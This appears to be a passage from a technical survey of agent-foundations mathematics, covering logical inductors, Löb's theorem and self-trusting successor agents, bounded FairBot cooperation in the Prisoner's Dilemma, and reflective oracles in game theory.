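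The choice of polynomial time is a convenience. Requiring the market to withstand only traders that run in time proportional to n² would allow a faster program that misses more patterns. A market built to withstand polynomial-time traders can also withstand stronger ones if one looks at it less often. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves this for the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the n-th number is 2^(2^n). If one treats these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on of a new market, and thins out the deductive process in the same way, the new market withstands every trader that runs in exponential time. By day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader in the original market has enough time to carry out what an exponential-time trader does on day n of the new one. It can copy that trader on the selected days and place no orders on the others,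 so if the exponential-time trader could exploit the new market, the polynomial-time trader could exploit the old one.

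## What logical inductors guarantee and what they leave out

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from it, usually by supposing that a logical inductor lacks a good property and describing a trader that could then profit without limit. The traders below follow sharp rules such as "buy below 40 cents", but the theory requires traders to react continuously to prices, so the proofs use orders that grow gradually near each threshold.

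### Convergence and coherence in the limit

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market.

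The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose φ and ψ provably exclude each other, and their prices settle at 30 cents each while "φ or ψ" settles at 50 cents. Once the deductive process has listed the exclusion, a trader can buy "φ or ψ" for 50 cents and sell φ and ψ for 60 cents together. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day without risk. Similar traders force the limiting price to be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, with a larger guaranteed distance from both for simpler sentences.

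Demski's procedure of building random theories also has coherent limits. The advantage of logical inductors lies in what they do before the limit.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Like an inductively coherent program, a logical inductor becomes confident of the theorems in a sequence that a program can write out quickly before the deductive process proves them. Suppose the deductive process proves the first theorem on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100, and so on. It doesn't prove the twentieth until day 10^19, but the inductor's credence in the n-th theorem on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

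Suppose a logical inductor's price for the n-th theorem on day n did not approach $1. The price would then be below, say, 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1, and then look for the next underpriced theorem. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk. The trader only has to check whether the deductive process has listed the theorem it holds, not prove the theorem itself. If its time limit makes it notice late, its profits are delayed but still unbounded. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who in their telling checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

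The theorem also covers predictions about programs. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. For each input, running the program yields a proof that the output is 0, 1 or 2. The inductor therefore becomes confident by day n that the n-th output will be one of these, even if the run will take another billion years. Its credences in the three outputs also come to total about 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together.

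Some programs run forever even though the axioms cannot prove that they do. The inductor's credence that such a program will eventually stop remains above 0. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the credence on day n that the n-th such program will stop within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows.

### Far digits of π

The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its value at (4, 4) in decimal. Let the n-th sentence be the claim that the digit of π whose position is the function's value at (n, n) is a 7. Presumably some of these sentences are true and others false, but no known efficient program can determine which.

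It is plausible but unproven that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out a set of these sentences about π in which 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten. If this is true, the inductor's credence in the n-th sentence on day n approaches 0.1. If the price instead kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for it to pay $1 or nothing, and then buy another. Ten shares would cost 50 cents and return $1 on average.

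Inductive coherence allows a credence of 0.91 in a 7 and 0.01 in each other digit, but logical induction rules this out for such a sequence. When the deductive process calculates a digit, the credence in each value moves to 0 or 1.

The frequency of true sentences can also fail to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain far digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The latest cluster always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences swings between roughly 90% or more and 10% or less. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is sensible but looks badly calibrated most of the time. A stronger theorem yields 0.5 here because it considers only strategies that limit how much they bet before earlier bets are settled. Such a strategy bets only a little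 on each cluster, and across clusters about half the digits should be even.

### Credences about its own credences

Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that calculates a logical inductor's credences. The inductor therefore has credences in sentences about its own credences, such as "the credence in φ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". If a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, can be written quickly, the inductor's credence in them approaches 1 on the days when the credence described is inside the range by at least a small margin, and 0 on the days when it is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as n grows.

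A trader enforces this by looking at two prices at once. If φ costs 65 cents and the sentence stating that price costs only 50 cents, the trader buys that sentence and waits for the deductive process to confirm it by running the inductor's program.

Self-knowledge of this kind seems to lead to a version of the liar paradox. Let χ be true exactly when the inductor's credence in χ on day n is below 0.8 (the earlier sentences used a threshold of 0.5). A reasoner limited to credences 0 and 1 would always be wrong about χ, because credence 0 makes χ true and credence 1 makes it false.

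A logical inductor's credences in a sequence of these sentences, one for each day, converge to 0.8. If the price on day n were 60 cents, χ would be true, and a trader who bought a share would eventually gain 40 cents. If the price were 90 cents, χ would be false, and a trader who sold a share would gain 90 cents. A trader could repeat these gains without limit unless the price converged to 80 cents.

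The sentence is still either true or false. It is true if the price is 79.999 cents and false if it is 80.001 cents, but traders cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in price. This is consistent with the theorem about self-knowledge, which does not cover credences within the margin. The inductor can assign probability near 1 to its credence being between 0.79 and 0.81 and still be uncertain which side of 0.8 it falls on.

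Garrabrant and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why this is reasonable. A friend who can read your credences with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." Growing confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and growing confident that it is false gives you a reason to believe it. The best you can do is to end up with a credence so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it as above or below.

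### Trust in future credences

A logical inductor's credence in a sentence today approximately equals the credence it expects to have on a chosen later day. Suppose a sentence φ costs 30 cents today, while an asset that pays φ's price on the later day costs 60 cents. A trader can buy φ and sell the asset. On the later day, the trader sells φ for the amount it owes on the asset, so it gains 30 cents whatever the later price is.

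A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its later credences. It might have credence 0.5 in φ and be sure that its later credence will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is then 0.5, as the theorem requires, but it expects to be completely wrong.

A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, the inductor's credence in φ, conditional on its later credence in φ being above p, is at least about p. If that conditional credence were only 0.4 when p was 0.9, a trader could buy φ for 40 cents in a bet that is called off unless the later price is above 90 cents. Whenever the bet went ahead, the trader could sell its share for more than 90 cents.

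The exact version of this principle is false, and an inductor should not satisfy it. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's later credence in φ will be below 0.5." Given that the later credence will be 0.5 or more, φ is certainly false, so the inductor should not adopt that credence. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later credence rises past p. Conditional only on its later credence being very close to 0.5, the inductor's current credence in φ is about 0.5.

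The theorem guarantees little when the supposition is very improbable. The two quantities it compares both approach 0 as the credence in the supposition does, so the comparison holds trivially. Still, the theorem gives a logical inductor more self-trust than a formal proof system can have. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

### Any prices for finitely many days

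All these results describe what happens as n grows without limit. Changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion, because a trader can gain only a finite amount on those days. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner sets every credence to 0 on day 23 and is still a logical inductor.

Suppose an engineer must decide today whether to launch a program, and a logical inductor on its thousandth day assigns a 2% probability to the program deleting a customer's files. If the engineer knows only that the estimate comes from a logical inductor, they have no reason to prefer it to 98%, because another logical inductor assigns 98% on its thousandth day. A good record on earlier days does not change this, because the criterion allows any finite sequence of estimates to follow any finite record. A machine that makes a million decisions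 before it is switched off could therefore match a logical inductor in all of them and be wrong every time.

The particular algorithm of 2016 does provide a finite guarantee, because it limits how much each trader can win. Suppose a trader gains at least a cent on each day that the credences in φ and not-φ miss a sum of 1 by 0.1 or more. If it is third in the algorithm's list, it can gain at most $48 from day 3 onwards, so there can be at most 4,800 such days from then on. If it is hundredth, the limit is about 8 × 10^32 days. The guarantee is therefore useful only for strategies near the top of the list. It also limits only the number of bad days and does not show when the last one will come.

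### The objection of Critch and Krueger

No algorithm can supply a general deadline for learning theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day by which the sentence's price would have risen above that threshold for good if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against the deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to less than $1, so it will eventually miss a deadline. But provability in arithmetic is undecidable, so no such program can exist.

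Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, object that the theory gives neither upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do nor usable estimates of how much computation it needs. They say that improving the model in these ways would be progress. The objection comes partly from within the project, since Critch co-wrote *Logical Induction*.

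Both omissions matter for applying the theory to a real machine. With an upper bound, one could argue that a system of a given size cannot yet predict, for example, how its overseers' software will behave. With an estimate of the computation needed, one could decide when a system's credences were good enough to act on. Although the theory gives no general deadline, researchers could still look for estimates for narrower classes of sentences, such as those that a calculation of known length will settle.

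*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives partial estimates of this kind for a related criterion, which concerns an agent's choices. If each hypothesis the agent considers takes about g(t) steps to calculate at time t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. This is possible because the agent keeps only finitely many hypotheses active at any time. The result covers the computation needed for each decision, not the number of decisions the agent must make before it chooses well.

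### Different inductors, different credences

Even in the limit, the criterion does not determine a unique set of credences. All inductors over the same consistent axioms eventually agree about the sentences that the axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree permanently about the rest.

Logical inductors over the same axioms can converge to different credences. Suppose the language includes symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms don't constrain, like the results of unseen coin tosses. One of the theorems implies that an inductor's limiting credence that the first n symbols are all true stays above some fixed positive number ε, however large n is. Swapping "true" and "false" for any of the symbols gives another logical inductor over the same axioms, because any trader that exploited the new credences would correspond to an equally efficient trader that exploited the originals. If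 all inductors had the same limits, these swaps would leave the limiting credences unchanged, so all 2^n patterns of true and false for the first n symbols would have the same credence, 1/2^n. That contradicts the theorem, because 1/2^n is below ε once n is large enough.

Two logical inductors may assign different credences just because their programs list the traders in different orders. This doesn't affect conclusions about what every inductor does in the limit, but it means that "the credence a logical inductor would have" in an open question usually has no definite value.

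*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) studies how to price bets on sentences that may never be settled. It proves that no computable rule can give every such sentence a price that converges to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. So requiring every inductor to converge to the truth cannot remove the disagreement between inductors.

The theorems also leave some credences undetermined for sentences that the axioms settle. If a sequence follows no pattern that an efficient trader can use, and the proportion of true sentences does not stabilize even for a strategy that waits for results, the theorems do not determine the credence in the n-th sentence on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call credences in badly behaved sequences "pure guesswork", although their later theorem covers examples like the clusters.

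### What the result supports

Defenders reply that the aim was to show that one reasoner can have many desirable properties at once, and to clear up confusion about what good reasoning without omniscience could be, not to offer a method for making decisions by a deadline. The 2016 paper supports this account. In it, Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction.

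"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. Two are built into logical induction, and ten more follow from those two. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining five. It is inefficient, cannot choose which questions to think about, and cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition on generalizations. It is unclear whether it handles old evidence well, or questions about what would follow if a theorem were false.

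This is good evidence that the twelve properties are compatible. It shows that a computable reasoner can have sensible credences in unproved sentences and can trust its own future credences without falling into paradox. Slowness doesn't undermine a proof that something is possible, just as it didn't undermine Shannon's point that a complete search could in principle play perfect chess.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) nevertheless says it is still unclear how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. A logical inductor over arithmetic is a sequence of computable credences, none of them fully coherent, and its coherent limit is not computable. If a solution must be a single function that is computable, coherent and gives credence 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, then no solution exists.

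The result gives much weaker support to predictions about real AI systems. To show that an idealization is harmless, we would want evidence that machines behave more like logical inductors as they come closer to satisfying the criterion. But a system either satisfies the criterion or doesn't, and any finite stretch of behaviour is compatible with it, so we can't use it to measure how close a machine is. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an experiment that would avoid this problem. Researchers would choose a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, use a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find prices at which the traders nearly stop trading, and test how well those prices respect logical relations in practice.

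## Reasoning about agents as powerful as oneself

An agent can't run an exact simulation of a successor or opponent as powerful as itself. Two equally powerful programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish, because every simulation contains another simulation. The agent therefore has to reason about the other agent in general terms, using facts such as the other agent's goals and the rule it follows.

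A chess player can predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict every move. Anyone who could predict every move could play just as well by making those moves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same situation for an AI system that becomes, or builds, something smarter than itself. The system should be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence in pursuit of the same goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Standard Bayesian decision theory can't describe it, because the theory assumes logical omniscience.

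### Löb's theorem and the problem of approving a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have proved each of them safe. A natural argument is that whatever the successor proves is true, so everything it does will be safe.

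A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this argument. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano arithmetic proves φ.

The system can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, the implication amounts to the claim that arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which means that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same reasoning applies to any stronger system of the usual kind.

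Let φ be "action b is safe", where b is dangerous. To approve the successor by the natural plan, the agent has to prove □φ → φ for every action that the successor might consider, including b. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that b and every other such action is safe, so its proofs would not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Making the successor more reliable would not help. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the change.

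The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Logicians can construct ψ so that arithmetic proves it equivalent to □ψ → φ, or informally "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Assume that arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. If ψ is provable, then so is the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is provable too, because one can check the proof of ψ.
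3. Putting these together, if ψ is provable, then φ is provable.
4. By the assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if ψ is provable, then φ.
5. Step 4 is exactly what ψ states, so arithmetic has now proved ψ.
6. Arithmetic can check that proof and conclude □ψ. By step 4, φ follows.

This argument does not depend on arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use. In the usual logics of knowledge, an agent knows every theorem, knows what follows from its knowledge, and knows that it knows these things. These logics also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, one can repeat Löb's argument with □φ read as "the agent knows φ" and prove every sentence, including contradictions. The standard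 logic of belief fails in the same way, although it assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. Assumptions that cause no trouble when agents reason about coins can therefore be inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

### Tiling agents

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. An agent could therefore approve a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could approve one with weaker axioms still. But each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

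In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors like themselves indefinitely. They called these tiling agents, because the design repeats like a tile in a pattern. They found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, no agent in either sequence falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. So although Löb's theorem rules out the natural plan, it doesn't make every generation weaker than the last.

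The constructions left out much of what a real successor would need. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post about the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a version for agents that act on probabilities rather than proofs, or a good version for bounded agents. A bounded agent can't search for the best possible action. It could accept any action above some threshold, which is known as satisficing, but Yudkowsky considered this too weak because such an agent can approve a successor that achieves much less than it could have. He also conceded that first-order logic is a poor way to represent most environments outside a computer chip. Six years later, *Embedded Agency* reported that the results still applied only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as satisficing.

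Logical inductors may offer a way to fill the first gap, since they approximately trust their own later credences. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, is now studying when one inductor should trust a different one, according to his mentor profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI. A logical inductor's trust in itself doesn't settle this question, because two inductors over the same axioms can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms leave open.

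### Why two FairBots cooperate

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting its own proofs, but it also makes a surprising kind of cooperation possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does, so the standard prediction for a single game is that both defect.

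The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One such program might cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither programmer would gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect. If one programmer adds even a comment to the code, however, the programs no longer match and both defect.

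Mihály Barász and colleagues proposed a less fragile program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

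The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch posed a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The two FairBots cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. This argument can be formalized in arithmetic using the programs' code, so arithmetic proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

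The dangerous action b and the FairBots differ in what would make □φ → φ true. A proof that the FairBots cooperate causes them to cooperate, because their programmers wrote them to respond to such proofs, whereas proving that b is safe does not make it safe.

The argument assumes an unlimited search. Against an opponent that always defects, there is no proof of cooperation to find, so FairBot would search forever without making a move. Because provability is undecidable, no program can determine in general when to stop searching. FairBot is therefore not a computer program in the usual sense, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) observes.

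### FairBot with a limited search

Critch's version, FairBotₖ, considers only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. There are finitely many strings of at most that length, so the search always ends. But the limit seems to rule out cooperation, because a proof about the opponent would be far longer than k symbols if it had to follow the opponent's search through all the strings of up to k symbols.

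To show that a shorter proof exists, Critch uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem is:

If arithmetic proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold K such that arithmetic proves p(k) for every k above K.

For the FairBots, p(k) is "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. Two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough.

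The proof has the same steps as the proof of Löb's theorem, but it also keeps track of length. The self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) is smaller than k but grows faster than the logarithm of k. The argument needs three things from the proof system:

- It must write numbers compactly. In binary, 10^100 takes 333 digits. In the traditional notation of Peano arithmetic, which writes 5 as SSSSS0, it would take more than 10^100 symbols, and no proof that mentioned k could fit within k symbols.
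- It must be able to check its own proofs at a limited cost. If φ has a proof of n symbols, the system must have a proof of that fact with at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E. The system must also be able to prove that it has this ability.
- The search limit must outgrow the cost of checking. For any constant c, f(k) must eventually be much larger than E(c log k).

Given these conditions, a single argument covers all values of k. Its length is fixed, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down. For large k, the proof fits easily within the limit. Each FairBotₖ can therefore predict an opponent as powerful as itself, because the proof uses the rule that the opponent follows rather than the details of its search.

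Critch extends the result to programs that are not copies of each other. Any two programs cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other will cooperate. Both limits must be large enough and allow extra symbols for the length of the opponent's code. The limits can differ, and the programs can be written in different languages.

### The missing threshold

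The published proof of the bounded theorem had a gap. Lionel Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. By the time the survey appeared in September, researchers had proved a version in Lean, but for a purpose-built proof calculus. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, the workshop paper Levine cites for this, covers nine programs and describes an automated system that re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes between them without human help.

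Levine lists two steps that remained for an ordinary proof system. The first was to show that the system meets the growth condition, and to do so inside the system itself, since a system can't always prove that one function outgrows another even when this is true. The second was then to use the repaired argument to calculate an explicit threshold K.

In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues gave a complete argument for one concrete system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and it measures a proof's length by the number of symbols. Critch had thought it reasonable to expect the effort of checking a proof to be proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that the effort is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in the length.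 Their Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, and 96,000 of those lines prove this bound. AI models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked all of it.

They did not calculate K either. At several points they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but gives no bound on its length. As a result, they have no value even for the k at which FairBotₖ starts to cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

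The degree of 16 suggests how large the guaranteed threshold could be. With all constants ignored, the polynomial gives (log₂ k)^16 for a proof of only log₂ k symbols. Apart from trivially small cases, this is less than k only when k exceeds about 3.5 × 10^32. The real threshold may be much lower, since a cleverer proof could reduce the degree. But even with k = 100 and an alphabet of ten symbols, FairBotₖ would have 10^100 strings of the maximum length to go through, so Duclaux and colleagues determined what their programs do by proving theorems about them rather than running them.

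Two FairBots still cooperate when their proof search has a limit, so their cooperation was not an artefact of unlimited computing power. But the theorem gives no figure yet for how large that limit must be, so an engineer can't tell whether it applies to a particular machine. Adding friction to the model of a sliding block, by contrast, also gives the value at which the block stops sliding. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest search limit k at which they cooperate.

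### Other programs with limited searches

Some results need no threshold on k. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked what happens when FairBotₖ meets CupodBotₖ, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of either program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof in their system into another valid proof of equal length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs choose opposite actions. Since FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates for every k.

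Limiting the proof search may change the outcome for another program, PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely exploit them. Barász and colleagues therefore preferred PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots with unlimited searches cooperate. To cooperate, each must prove that the other's proof search would fail against the program that always defects. This can't be proved in arithmetic without assuming that arithmetic is consistent, so the original PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system for this check.

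A bounded PrudentBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search for a proof of up to k symbols fails. This is not always possible. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the system proves only true sentences, the search fails and the program defects. The sentence "this program defects" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

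Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate. If they cooperate for large k, then the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether it can, and the same open problem leaves 9 of the 78 pairings in their main table of twelve programs undecided. So although FairBot's cooperation carries over from unbounded to bounded agents, similar results may not.

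The open problem also matters for approving successors. For any particular n, arithmetic can prove that no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, by going through all of them. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent an agent from trusting a successor whose proofs have a fixed maximum length. But a proof that checks every case is enormously long, and an agent that relied on it would again have to be much more powerful than its successor. To approve a successor with the same limit as its own, an agent would need at least a short proof that no proof within that limit ends in a contradiction.

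Self-fulfilling proofs can also cause harm. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and they expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, it defects against everyone. If there is a short proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is also provable, because an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true. The program would find that proof and defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect, whatever its opponent does. A similar self-fulfilling proof causes the five-and-ten problem in decision theory.

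A program can avoid proofs altogether by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but the chain ends when one of them cooperates outright, after about 100 programs on average. Every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Levine reports that supporters of this method consider it more robust than using Löb's theorem. Unlike FairBotₖ, however, it cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects. It is also less useful for approving a successor, since nobody can simulate everything that a more powerful machine will do over its working life.

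### Reflective oracles

Bounded FairBots weaken the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) strengthens it instead, so that agents can model one another exactly. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that oracle.

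A question to the oracle consists of a program T, the history that T has seen so far, and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

If a program might never output anything, the oracle treats it as if it had a definite probability of outputting 1, within the range that its behaviour allows. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle may use any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, but must use the same one for every p.

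Random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer at that value. In much the same way, when a sentence says that a logical inductor's credence in it is below 0.8, the inductor's credence settles at the threshold of 0.8, where neither answer is forced.

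The same mechanism lets two agents predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the oracle's answers implied that Ann would show heads with a probability above one half, Bob would certainly show tails. Ann would then certainly show tails too, which contradicts the oracle's answers. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction, as does any probability other than one half for Bob. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if both players show heads with probability one half.

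These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents play a Nash equilibrium whenever they use a shared reflective oracle to predict the results of their actions and then choose the best action. The randomness in their play comes from the oracle, whereas game theorists often just assume that players randomize. The agents also need no special theory of players, because each treats the others as part of its environment. AIXI can't do this with agents as powerful as itself.

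### Learning to predict other players

The agents in matching pennies know which game they are playing and whom they face. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a harder case, in which players meet repeatedly and have to learn each other's strategies. They showed that Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other players, and may be too complicated to be among the strategies they consider possible.

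*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with reflective oracles. Its set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies from the set they face. In a known game that repeats forever, players who use these best responses come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

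If the players start without knowing the game, they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. These players also approach an approximate equilibrium. An earlier version of the work, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), focused on unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and the 2025 paper supplies one.

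### Why no program can be a reflective oracle

If a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that a reflective oracle answers "yes" to any question, a second program could use it to contradict the oracle. The second program would calculate the probability that the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether that same program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half. It would then output 0 if the calculated probability was at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The second program uses no randomness, so the oracle has to give a definite answer about it, and any definite answer is wrong. Hence no program can calculate the oracle's probabilities this accurately. A program that merely consults the oracle can't cause this contradiction, because it receives a single random answer and has no access to the underlying probability.

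*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that reflective oracles can't be used to determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, because their random answers hide too much information. It also shows that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any stage.

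In the 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues extend this to the players themselves by showing that the strategies that approach equilibrium are limit-computable too, even in an unknown game. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies the same idea to prediction. Ordinary Solomonoff induction includes programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. A reflective oracle completes these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and a machine with access to the oracle can calculate them. Such a machine can also generate sequences that follow any probabilities calculated in this way, so a predictor that uses the oracle can belong to the class of things it predicts.

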